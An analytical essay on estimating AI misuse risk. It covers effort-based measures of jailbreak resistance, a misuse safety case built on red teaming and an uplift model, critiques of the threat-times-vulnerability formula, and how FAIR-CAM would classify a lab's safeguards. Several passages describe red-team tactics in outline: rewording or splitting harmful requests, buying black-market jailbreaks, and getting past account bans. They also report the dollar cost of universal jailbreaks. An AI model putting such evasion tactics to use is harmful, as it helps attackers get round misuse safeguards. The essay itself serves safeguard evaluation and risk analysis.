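Effort could serve as the unit of control strength that FAIR lacks. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, took the idea from reliability engineering, which describes a machine by how long it runs before it fails. Clock time is a poor measure of security, since a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They replaced it with the effort that attackers spend, which might include money, time and experience, and described a system's security by the function

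R(e) = Pr(E > e)

where E is the effort needed for the next breach. R(e) is then the chance that the system withstands an attack of effort e. How much effort attackers will actually spend in a year is a separate matter, and a forecast of breaches needs both. Unlike a percentile, the effort needed does change when a new tool makes every attacker twice as fast: it halves.

Researchers now score AI models' safeguards this way. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. FAR.AI, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and calculated what an attacker using its toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as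 a reusable method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, an attack that worked in every field tested cost $58 to develop. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and estimated that one would probably cost more than $14,000.

These figures are the cost of finding a jailbreak with one set of tools and little skill. For some of the models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Somebody who copies a published jailbreak pays nothing to find it. It is also unclear whether $14,000 is a lot of money to an attacker, since in the safety case described next, people with up to $30,000 count as novices.

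### From harmful requests to an effort curve

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the whole argument from tests of safeguards to a decision about release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper's example is for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the harm the assistant adds stays below a stated threshold. The paper doesn't specify the kind of harm, though several passages are written with pathogen development in mind. Its attackers are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it counts an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

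The method builds on the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* of February 2025. Under those principles, a developer should state what its safeguards must prevent, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments and judge whether this is sufficient. Someone still has to choose what to measure and what result would be good enough. The Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one way to make these choices, based on how much safeguards "slow down bad actors".

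The developer begins by having specialists write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered to carry out a harmful project. The requests should cover every stage of the project, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would ask them. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to testers, the developer can substitute safer ones, but must then show that the safeguards treat both kinds alike. The team that builds the safeguards never sees the requests, so it cannot tune the safeguards to them.

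A red team, people paid to attack the system, then tries to get the assistant to answer the requests. Clymer and colleagues want the red teamers to be at least as good at this as the novices they stand in for. Red teamers may reword a request, split it into parts, start with whichever looks easiest, or buy a jailbreak on the black market. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the unprotected assistant would give). Red teamers see the score and can try again, whereas a real novice might discover a wrong answer only when the next step of the project fails. Contractors earn a bonus for the risk they reveal, are dropped if they do much worse than the others, and own no shares in the developer. Each person's results are plotted as a curve of requests answered against time spent.

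Red teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks, so the developer leaves their accounts open and adds time to their score whenever a ban would have occurred. A separate red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate to account for methods that would be illegal to try. If getting a new account takes five days, a red teamer who works for six days and would have been banned twice gets a score of sixteen days.

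Repairs to the safeguards raise a similar problem. The hypothetical developer retrains its models every 24 hours on any newly discovered jailbreaks. A red teamer with a new universal jailbreak could finish the list before the next repair, but a novice who can use only three answers a day would get only three in that time. During the test, the developer therefore makes repairs after every three answers as well as every 24 hours.

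Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test. Because this extrapolation is difficult, Clymer and colleagues prefer a red team that keeps working for as long as the assistant is on the market.

### From effort to attacks a year

A delay prevents an attack only if the attacker gives up before it is over. The next step, which the paper calls an uplift model, therefore compares the time that an attack takes with the time that attackers will invest. (Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance, speed or scale of success that comes from using AI.)

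Experts estimate the number of attempts a year, a, the damage from each success, D, and the distribution of the time that attackers will invest, f(t). They also estimate the probability that an attempt succeeds after t days of effort. They do this for a world without the assistant, which gives the curve p_none(t), and for an assistant without safeguards, which gives p_pre(t). The red team's results turn p_pre into p_post, the curve for the protected assistant:

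p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests answered, Q is the number of requests a novice makes per day with the unprotected assistant, and E(r) is the number of days spent evading safeguards to get r answers. A novice with r answers has the same chance of success with or without safeguards, but safeguards delay those answers by E(r) days.

The yearly risk in each situation is then:

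R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_pre = a × D × ∫ p_pre(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The integral averages the chance of success over the lengths of time attackers might spend. In FAIR's terms, a is threat event frequency, the integral is vulnerability and D is loss magnitude. The harm that the protected assistant adds is R_post − R_none, and the developer compares this figure with its threshold. The paper prints p_pre in the equation for R_none, but this must be a mistake, since its definitions introduce p_none for this case.

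To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose novices make ten attempts a year, and an attempt succeeds if the novice keeps going until the work is done. With an unprotected assistant, the work takes 60 days at one request a day. Safeguards add a day and a half per request, bringing the total to 150 days. Without an assistant, the work takes 240 days. Suppose also that attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution, so those still working have the same chance of giving up each day, however long they have been at it. If their mean patience is m days, the share who last w days is e^(−w/m).

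| | Days of work | Successes a year, mean patience 60 days | Successes a year, mean patience 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected assistant | 60 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| Protected assistant | 150 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| No assistant | 240 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

(The table ignores the two-week minimum for an attempt. Giving everybody two more weeks of patience would raise the figures for the less patient group by about a quarter and those for the other group by about 4%.)

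The safeguards cut successful attacks by 78% when attackers have a mean patience of 60 days, but by only 22% when the mean is 365 days. They delay attackers by 90 days in both cases, so a lab cannot say how much protection its safeguards give without saying which attackers it expects. The reduction for patient attackers is larger if we count only the harm that AI adds. These attackers would succeed 5.2 times a year without any assistant. An assistant without safeguards adds 3.3 successes a year, and the safeguards prevent 56% of those.

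With the misprint, R_none would use p_pre and therefore equal R_pre. In the example, the uplift for the less patient group would then be 0.8 − 3.7 = −2.9, and the developer would conclude that releasing its assistant prevents about three attacks a year.

An average delay can also be misleading. If the safeguards delay half the attackers by 180 days and the other half not at all, the average is still 90 days, but the less patient group succeeds 1.9 times a year instead of 0.8. Nearly all of those successes come from the attackers who weren't delayed. The uplift model treats E(r) as a distribution, so it can account for this variation, but a single published figure for the effort a jailbreak takes would not show it.

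### How long attackers persist

The model relies on experts to estimate attackers' patience, and they can start from records of terrorism. The National Institute of Justice's *A Look at Terrorist Behavior* (2008) compared attacks in the United States and found that planning took an average of 92 days for international terrorists and 14 days for environmental terrorists. It warns that a few plots that took years distort the averages. If mean patience were 92 days, the safeguards in the example would cut successes by 62%. If it were 14 days, hardly anyone would last the 60 days the work takes even without safeguards, and the unprotected assistant would lead to about one success every seven years.

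However, planning time is only a rough guide to patience. The records list three months for someone who was prepared to carry on for a year but needed only three months, and they mostly omit people who gave up.

Lone attackers are closer to the novices in the safety case. Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues (2018), in *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, studied 55 of them in Europe and North America and found that planning and preparation generally began months or even years before the attack or arrest. They call their timing data suggestive because the sources were often vague about dates, and they picked well-documented cases. Most of these people used guns or explosives, so their cases are weak evidence of how long a novice would persist with a failing laboratory project. Still, the study gives a developer no reason to assume that lone attackers lose interest within a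 few weeks.

It also suggests that a delay can work even on patient people, by giving others more time to notice them. Of the 55, 86% told someone about their extremist beliefs, and the authorities suspected 27% of involvement in terrorism while they were preparing. Suppose the patient attackers in the example face a constant risk of arrest and would be caught after a year on average. They then behave like attackers with a mean patience of about six months, and the safeguards cut their successes by 39% instead of 22%. An analyst can include the risk of arrest by shortening the time they expect attackers to invest.

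### Six assumptions

The uplift model rests on six assumptions:

1. Novices can succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time that an attack takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant, and merely spend more time evading safeguards.
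6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The fourth assumption is the hardest to make conservative. Schuurman and colleagues argue that people stay motivated to attack only if they feel able to carry out the attack. An assistant that makes a project seem feasible could therefore lead more novices to start and keep them trying for longer, as well as speed up their work.

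The effect could be large. In the example, the protected assistant adds 0.6 successes a year when mean patience is 60 days, but it would add 1.7 if using it raised the mean to 90 days. To capture this, the model would need separate distributions of patience with and without the assistant. Entering 90 days throughout would also raise the number of attacks expected without the assistant, and give an uplift of only 1.2. The model could also overstate the uplift. Refusals and bans might discourage people, and if they lowered mean patience to 40 days, the assistant would add almost nothing.

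The independence assumption looks weak too, for reasons Littlewood and colleagues gave in 1993. Attackers learn from one another, and even someone who has tried half of all possible passwords without success has information worth selling. A single flaw can also allow many further breaches with little effort. For AI safeguards, the equivalent is a universal jailbreak posted online. The red team can look for these on the internet and on black markets, so their effect should show up in the effort curves, but successes will still come in clusters.

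The fifth assumption can make safeguards look better than they are. In the example, if evading them took 300 days, the model's novices would spend 360 days on an attack that takes 240 without the assistant. They would succeed less often than if the assistant did not exist, so its uplift would be negative. Some real novices might waste their time like this, but others would work without the assistant, use it only for requests it answers readily, or try another company's assistant. A cautious developer would count any negative uplift as zero.

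The assumption about requests per day suits laboratory work, where one answer may lead to several days of experiments. It suits hacking less well, since an attacker writing and testing code can use many answers in an afternoon.

### A sudden universal jailbreak

Safeguards that hold on the day of release may fail later, when many more people are trying to break them. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer release the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and keep testing the safeguards afterwards. If the risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the developer fixes the problem or restricts access within a month.

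A Monte Carlo simulation of the worst case tests whether a month is soon enough. Novices start attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Anyone partway through an attempt then continues at the faster, unprotected pace, starting from the point on the unprotected curve that matches their chance of success so far. The simulation assumes that a novice's further progress depends only on that chance and on the assistant, and that the jailbreak does not attract new attackers.

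With the paper's example settings, risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The developer's one-month response period starts when it identifies the danger, so it has about two months to do that.

Other settings leave much less time. In the worked example where attackers have a mean patience of 60 days and progress is measured by the number of requests answered, the rate of success rises from 0.8 a year on the day of the jailbreak to 1.7 after 30 days and 3.7 after 60. The developer has about 52 days to respond if the threshold is three successes a year, but only eight if it is one. These figures follow the paper's pseudo-code, which counts a success on the day an attacker stops investing time. If a success counts on the day the work is done, the rate immediately jumps to about two a year because attackers who had nearly finished speed up. It then passes three a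 year after 15 days. A developer that wants a month to respond therefore needs safeguards that normally keep the risk well below the threshold.

Developers can act much faster than that once they know about a problem. In 2025, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported a way to bypass ChatGPT Agent's security protections, OpenAI fixed it within one business day. The bypass relied partly on ordinary software flaws, though, which may be easier to repair than a universal jailbreak. Noticing the problem may take longer than fixing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, agree that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but say that researchers who find one have no safe and reliable way to tell them. The hypothetical developer pays for reported jailbreaks, and without a program like that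 it could easily use up its two months.

### Where the method fits badly

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than no model. They handle this uncertainty mainly by choosing cautious inputs, such as a red team that is more skilled than the novices and may tackle the requests in any order. Each choice raises the estimate by an unknown amount. The result is meant to be an upper bound, which is enough for deciding whether to release an assistant but too high for a FAIR analyst who wants the expected number of losses. Clymer and colleagues also warn that an evaluation with too many cautious choices risks "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no good reason.

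The restriction to novices matters more. The developer has to argue separately that its assistant cannot push risk above the threshold by helping anyone else, and for that it relies on experts' interpretation of capability tests. Well-funded professionals may be more patient than novices and better at evading safeguards. If so, a delay would hinder them least, even though they could do the most damage.

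The method also suits some kinds of harm better than others. If many routes lead to the same harm, specialists will struggle to write a representative set of requests, and the developer may have to test the safeguards on tasks that are unusually easy to get help with. If an attacker needs only a few answers, the safeguards can delay them only a few times, and one lucky jailbreak may be enough. If the harm follows within days, the developer has no time to repair anything. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast-moving threats as an open question.

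## The case against multiplying threat by vulnerability

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US government created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which had to decide which targets to protect and which weapons to prepare for. Many of its analysts worked with a formula that a FAIR analyst would recognise:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In the formula, threat is the probability of an attack, whereas FAIR uses the number of attempts per year. The other two factors are FAIR's vulnerability and loss magnitude. The department used the formula for rare attacks by people who plan, so the dispute over it is probably the closest thing to a test of FAIR's arithmetic on the worst kinds of AI misuse, though nobody involved was writing about AI.

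Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that the formula is a poor guide to dividing a security budget. It does not adjust for correlations between the factors, and the risks of separate targets cannot be added to get a total. For example, a group with the means for one attack may threaten two cities but will hit only one. Cox also objected to guessing the probability of an intelligent opponent's actions without modelling how that opponent pursues a goal. He preferred a two-level calculation, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence based on those responses.

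### Decisions treated as chance events

The department's 2006 bioterrorism assessment became the main test case. The National Research Council reviewed it in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) and found problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way it represented terrorists' behaviour.

The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by expected deaths. The council's committee explained in the chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006* that analysts followed each attack through a tree of 17 stages, using a method from nuclear reactor safety. Five stages were opportunities for the authorities to detect or stop the attack. The other twelve were the terrorists' choices, such as which target to attack, which agent to use and how to produce it. Experts gave every option a probability,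 much as an engineer would estimate how often a pump fails to start.

The committee held that the probabilities of an adversary's choices "should be the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". The department's model took them as inputs, so if scientists discovered that an agent was far less deadly than they had thought, its expected deaths would fall but terrorists would remain just as likely to choose it. The experts had given three of the 28 agents about 80% of the total probability, so a mistake of this kind could distort the whole ranking. Norman Rasmussen, who led the 1975 reactor study behind the method, had warned in 1976 that failures are not random when people cause them deliberately.

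The chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* offers three replacements. The first is a decision tree in which terrorists always choose the option with the highest expected damage, and only events outside their control have probabilities. The second is a three-stage optimisation in which the defender makes investments too large to hide, the attacker observes them and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then uses what those investments bought to limit the damage. This calculation produces the attack probabilities, which are the mix of attacks that serves the attacker best. The third, from game theory, generates many random payoff tables and counts how often each decision is best.

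These models require an assumption about what the attacker wants. The committee assumed that terrorists want to maximise whatever the defender wants to minimise, and noted that an attacker with a different goal would do less harm than the model predicts. The assumption is reasonable for a small group planning mass murder, but it fits a ransomware gang badly because the gang wants money.

### What attackers can find out first

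Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, illustrated the objection with small examples. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who sees the ranking picks the middle one because he reasons that the defender has prepared for the top two and that the bottom two probably won't work. The attacks the experts called most likely then have no chance of happening. A different attacker, with no idea what would work, might choose whichever attack is ranked first, and a random ranking would then have been just as accurate.

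Keeping the analysis secret would prevent both problems, but attackers can do their own research. In another example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides believe that attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people if the defender has done nothing. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which cuts its death toll to 100,000 if it succeeds, or lightly against both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000.

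A conventional analysis predicts attack B, so the defender puts all the protection there. But the attacker may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work, and switch to A if it wouldn't. Brown and Cox calculated the lives saved in that case. The table applies their assumptions to two other cases they describe.

| What the attacker can learn in advance | Expected deaths, heavy protection against B | Expected deaths, light protection against both |
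|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating defenses on the more likely attack is the better choice only if the attacker learns nothing about them. This is worrying for AI safeguards because attackers can test them easily. Before committing months to a project, anyone with an account can ask a chatbot a disguised question and see whether it answers.

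Attackers can also wait for a good opportunity. Brown and Cox describe one who strikes only on days when the chance of success is at least p. The higher p is, the rarer the attacks and the more often they succeed. The success rate therefore depends on the attacker's patience as well as on the defences. In AI misuse, a patient attacker might do nothing until somebody posts a working jailbreak.

Their last example concerns historical records. It uses invented data on two kinds of attack by two kinds of attacker:

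| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the easier attack for both groups, but A looks easier in the bottom row of the table, only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who has only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If this pushed every attacker to B and the success rates in the table held, successful attacks would rise from 615 to about 1,030. FAIR's rule against mixing attackers of different capability would prevent this mistake if the analyst could tell them apart, but a lab often can't do that from its own account records.

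### A jailbreak that is public half the time

The correlation problem arises even without a cunning opponent. Suppose a jailbreak for some model is public throughout half of all years and none is public in the other half. A public jailbreak makes attempts more likely to succeed and attracts more people to try.

| | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak public | 100 | 50% | 50 |
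| No public jailbreak | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Average of the two | 60 | 26% | 25.2 |

The true average is 25.2 loss events a year. An analyst who estimates the two factors separately will multiply 60 attempts by 26% and get 15.6, which is 38% too low. The missing part is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

mean(attempts × success) = mean(attempts) × mean(success) + covariance

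In a year with a public jailbreak, attempts are 40 above their average and the chance of success is 0.24 above its average. In the other years, both are below average by the same amounts. The covariance is the average product of these deviations:

½ × (40 × 0.24) + ½ × (−40 × −0.24) = 9.6

Adding 9.6 to 15.6 gives 25.2. A Monte Carlo simulation makes the same error if it draws the two inputs independently, as the basic FAIR procedure does. Half of the simulated years combine 100 attempts with a 2% chance of success, or 20 attempts with a 50% chance, and neither combination occurs in this example.

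The error can be proportionally worse when the bad state is rarer. If a jailbreak is public in only one year in ten, the true average is 5.4 loss events and the product of the averages is 1.9, so the forecast is too low by a factor of nearly three.

Multiplying averages can also overstate the risk. If the strong safeguards drew 100 attempts and the weak ones only 20, the true average would be 6 loss events rather than the estimated 15.6. This might happen if the analyst counted each prompt as an attempt, since people send more prompts when theirs fail. It could also happen if patient attackers try rarely but usually succeed. An analyst therefore cannot assume that treating the factors as independent will overstate the risk, or that it will understate it.

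### Quiet years and very bad ones

Even after the average is corrected to 25.2, it is a misleading guide to any particular year. A Poisson model with that average predicts between 15 and 35 loss events in nearly every year, but almost no year in the example falls in that range. If losses follow a Poisson distribution within each state, about a third of years have no losses, which would happen once in roughly 90 billion years under the single Poisson model. About 46% of years have more than 40 losses, which would happen once in about 400 years under the single model.

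A measure of spread shows the same thing. For a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean, so here it would be 25.2. When the underlying rate itself varies, its variance is added on top:

25.2 + 24.8² ≈ 640

Each state's rate differs from the average by 24.8. The standard deviation is about 25 loss events, compared with 5 in the Poisson model. Peters and Eian found the same kind of excess variation in records of real security incidents.

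The variation in annual losses also depends on how long each state lasts. If the jailbreak appeared or disappeared at random every month instead of every year, the average would still be 25.2, but the standard deviation would fall to about 9 because good and bad months would partly cancel out. A lab that repairs jailbreaks quickly may therefore have fewer losses and less variation from year to year, though its losses would still come in bursts within each year.

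Clustering also changes what a lab should conclude from its first loss. In a Poisson model with a known rate, one loss doesn't change the forecast for later losses. In the example with year-long states, a loss in the first week of January raises the probability that a jailbreak is public from 50% to about 99%, and the forecast for the rest of the year almost doubles, from 25 losses to 48. A lab that waited for its annual review to update its forecast would miss this evidence.

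The National Academies committee made a broader version of this point about terrorism. The 2006 assessment used a constant Poisson rate of attacks. The committee thought that any detected attack, even a failed one, would almost surely invalidate that rate, because both sides would change their behaviour. Analysts would then have to re-estimate much of the model and run it again.

The department had tried to allow for repeated attacks, but got the formula wrong. If each further attack has a 90% chance of succeeding, the expected number of successes, counting the first, before the authorities stop an attack is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The original formula gave 1.25. After the committee objected, a revised formula gave 91. Even the correct formula holds only if every further attack has the same chance of success, which the committee thought unrealistic.

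### What the defenders of the product can answer

The FAIR product is exact if vulnerability means the chance of success *given that an attempt is made*. In the jailbreak example, an average year has 60 attempts and 25.2 successes, so 42% of attempts succeed, and 60 × 0.42 = 25.2. The 26% figure averages over years instead of attempts, so it gives too much weight to quiet years. The analyst's error was using that figure as the vulnerability, not multiplying.

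A lab could easily make this mistake. If it counted attempts and successes over many years, it would arrive at 42%, but few labs will have such a record for serious misuse. If it instead tested its safeguards on randomly chosen days, it would arrive at 26%. Its forecast would then be too low even if the tests were flawless, because testers, unlike attackers, would not turn up in greater numbers when a jailbreak was public.

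The committee's own advice to DHS has the same problem. The committee told the department to replace each uncertain probability in its tree with a single average, and proved that this makes no difference at any one fork. But along a path through two forks, the averages give the right answer only if the uncertainties are unrelated or the second average is conditional on having taken the first branch. Here the second average would have to be 42%.

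A simpler remedy is to treat the two states as separate scenarios. The analyst multiplies 100 by 50% for one and 20 by 2% for the other, then weights the results by how often each state occurs. In a simulation, the computer draws the state first, then uses that state's values for both factors. This corrects the average and, unlike a single vulnerability of 42%, preserves the clusters. Murray and colleagues similarly take all the factors in a simulated run from one expert, but this doesn't link attempts to success across different states of the world.

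The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted part of this defence. It found the product sound for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes but "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. The committee wrote that conditional estimates can still be multiplied in principle if they capture the dependence between factors, but that feedback, where a choice that affects one factor changes another, is harder to represent.

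Feedback matters most when a lab wants to know what a new safeguard would achieve. Suppose the safeguard cuts attackers' success rate during a public jailbreak from 50% to 25%. If there are still 100 attempts, loss events fall from 50 to 25. If the worse odds deter 60 of those attempts, loss events fall to 10. If attackers respond to failure by trying twice as often, loss events stay at 50. An analyst cannot tell from the old records which of these will happen, however carefully they condition on them, because the records describe behaviour under the old safeguards.

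Some risk models do include attackers' responses to defenses. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007) proposed a framework in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection* in which the likelihood of each attack shifts with the defender's investments. Wang and colleagues' Bayesian-network version of FAIR, with its game-theoretic extension, can also represent dependence between factors. An analyst using such models has to estimate how attackers respond, including whether they switch to another company's AI model, and may have no better data for this than for the number of attempts.

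The most direct defence of probability came from Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They reviewed a range of approaches, including the one the committee had criticised, and thought no single method was likely to be enough. In the passages that Brown and Cox quote, they call expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They also say that all probabilities depend on the analyst's current knowledge, and that terrorism is not fundamentally different from natural or engineered hazards in this respect. On this view, a probability of attack expresses the analyst's uncertainty about what terrorists will decide, and doesn't imply that they decide at random.

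Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already account for what terrorists know, and that the critics' toy examples did not show their methods would work on problems of realistic size. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that one small counterexample can disprove a general claim, and that analysts cannot account for facts that only the attackers know.

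Brown and Cox are right about counterexamples, but their two-attack example also supports Ezell and colleagues. The defender finds the better policy by using ordinary probabilities that account for what the attacker might learn. Suppose the attacker will either learn nothing or learn whether B would work. If the chance of learning whether B would work is above 62.5%, light protection of both targets is better. If it is below, heavy protection against B is better. A defender following Ezell and colleagues would estimate that chance.

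Brown and Cox doubt that anyone can do this reliably. They recommend choosing the policy with the smallest expected loss in the worst plausible case, which here means protecting both. But if the attacker has learned nothing, protecting both raises expected deaths from 60,000 to 120,000.

For the more common kinds of AI misuse, the defenders of multiplying threat by vulnerability seem to have the stronger argument. Many separate fraudsters or ransomware gangs produce a roughly stable rate, and an analyst can split scenarios when a known event, such as a published jailbreak, changes it. The critics' case is much stronger for a handful of capable people planning one catastrophic attack, where there may be no rate to estimate and the attackers choose when to act.

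### Acting on capability instead

Labs can choose safeguards based on what a model could help somebody do, without estimating how many people will try to misuse it or how often they will succeed. They already do this when they use if-then rules that tie safeguards to capability thresholds.

Similarly, Brown and Cox point out that the US military assesses infrastructure against the worst attacks adversaries are capable of, without guessing what they are likely to do. A lab can also test a model's capabilities before release, when there are no misuse attempts to count. A finding that a model can help design a weapon remains true if attackers read it, whereas an attacker who learns that experts consider an attack unlikely may choose it for that reason.

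A threshold works best when harms are so severe that nobody would accept even a few, and when estimates of their likelihood differ so widely that they would only delay a decision. Its weakness, as Murray and colleagues pointed out, is that harm depends on much more than capability. In the jailbreak example, the model has the same capability every year, while expected losses vary from 0.4 to 50. If the lab reduced the share of years with a public jailbreak from a half to a tenth, average losses would fall from 25.2 to 5.4, but a capability test would not detect the improvement.

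US disaster grants show the problem with dropping likelihood. The National Research Council found that FEMA, the federal disaster agency, had set vulnerability to 1 for every applicant to its risk-based grants, partly because it lacked the staff to assess them all. For most of these programmes, it weighted threat at only 20% and consequence at 80%. Since population dominated the estimate of consequences, FEMA was roughly using population in place of risk. A lab that set its safeguards by capability alone could similarly end up always giving its most capable model the most protection, regardless of who was using it or why.

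Nor does a threshold remove judgements about likelihood altogether, because safeguards cost money and turn away legitimate users. Suppose a set of safeguards costs $20 million a year in total and would prevent 80% of successful attacks, each of which would do $1 billion of damage. The safeguards are worth their cost if, without them, there would be more than

$20 million / (0.8 × $1 billion) = 0.025

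successful attacks a year, or one every 40 years. A lab that adopts them for the sake of preventing that damage is acting as if attacks would be more frequent than that, whether or not anyone has written the number down.

Calculating the break-even point is much easier for experts than making a full forecast, because they only have to judge whether the true frequency is above or below once in 40 years. If their estimates range from once a year to once in ten years, the tenfold disagreement doesn't affect the decision, because every estimate is above the break-even point. If the estimates range from once in ten years to once in 100, they fall on both sides of it, and the lab must either find better evidence or decide how much it is willing to pay to be safe.

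## Which term a lab's safeguards belong in

The break-even calculation assumed that safeguards would prevent 80% of successful attacks. To estimate a figure like that, an analyst must decide which of FAIR's terms the safeguards change. Safeguards might keep attackers away from the model, discourage them from trying, or stop them when they try. They might also make no difference to the attack itself, because someone a chatbot refuses to help can still attack a hospital without it.

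FAIR has no obvious place for a lab's safeguards because Jones designed it for organisations defending their own property. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT), Version 3.0.1* defines an asset as information or an information system, and a loss event as an attacker breaching or impairing that asset. In AI misuse, the attacker first tries to get help from a model that the lab protects with tools such as classifiers, then uses that help against a victim with separate defences. Neither the lab nor the victim controls the other's defences.

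### Jailbreak, harmful output or harm

The FAIR Institute tells analysts to specify the type of harm when they define a scenario. For AI misuse, the loss event could be a jailbreak, a harmful output, or harm in the real world. The FAIR Institute's *How to Get Started with FAIR Analysis for GenAI Risk* summarises a 2023 conference session in which Brandon Sloane, who worked on AI risk at Meta, asked whether an offensive joke generated by an AI was a loss event for every person who saw it. He called this an open question for the FAIR community.

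The choice of term for the safeguards changes the vulnerability. Suppose 200 people a year try to use a model in an attack. Thirty find a working jailbreak, but ten of those get answers too poor to use, so 20 get real help. All 200 then attack their victims. Attacks succeed 3% of the time with the model's help and 0.5% without it, so the 20 cause 0.6 successful attacks a year and the other 180 cause 0.9.

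| What counts as a loss event | Loss events a year | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | 30 | 15% |
| A harmful output | 20 | 10% |
| Real-world harm | 1.5 | 0.75% |

All three vulnerabilities are correct, but a lab that multiplied its 15% jailbreak rate by the damage from a successful attack would overstate the expected harm twentyfold. It would also be wrong about where most of the harm comes from, since 0.9 of the 1.5 successful attacks involve no help from the model.

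People who test safeguards usually look at model outputs. The AI Security Institute, for example, defines misuse safeguards as technical measures to prevent users from "eliciting harmful information or actions" from models. This is practical because testers can observe outputs without waiting for an attack. An estimate of harm to victims also has to account for what happens after the output, so "loss event" means real-world harm from here on.

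### Prevention, detection and response

The original FAIR model does not describe how defences affect each factor, as the FAIR Institute's *A FAIR Framework for Effective Cyber Risk Management* (2025) acknowledges. To fill this gap, the institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025) sets out an extension that classifies defences by what they do.

Defences can prevent a loss event in three ways. Avoidance reduces contact frequency, as when a firewall blocks access to a system. Deterrence reduces the probability of action, for instance by making attackers think they will get caught. Resistance reduces the probability that an attack succeeds. Detection and response limit the damage once a loss event has begun.

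A single preventive defence can be enough to stop a loss event, so FAIR-CAM connects the three kinds of preventive defence with a logical OR. Response depends on detection, which requires three things together: evidence of the activity, somebody or something to review it, and a way to tell illicit activity from normal use.

Most of a lab's safeguards fit these categories:

| Safeguard | What it mainly changes | FAIR-CAM function |
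|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and vetted access | Contact frequency with the model | Avoidance |
| Bans and reports to the police | Probability of action | Deterrence |
| Refusal training and classifiers | Control strength of the model | Resistance |
| Monitoring of accounts | Time until the lab notices misuse | Detection |
| Closing an account during an attack | Time the attacker can keep using the model | Response |

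The model's assistance belongs in the attacker's threat capability against the victim, since the FAIR Institute includes in threat capability the resources an attacker can use. A lab can reduce this assistance by removing dangerous knowledge from the model, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the main American labs, describes such methods as largely experimental in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A lab can also help potential victims find and repair flaws in their software, which raises the control strength of the victims' defences rather than that of the model's safeguards.

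Some of these assignments are debatable. FAIR-CAM lists authentication under resistance, which makes sense when an attacker is trying to break a login. A lab's identity checks fit better under contact frequency, because someone without an account can't ask the model anything. OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), similarly allows a safety claim about access alone, namely that the people given access will not use the model for severe harm. Either assignment works as long as the analyst counts the identity checks only once.

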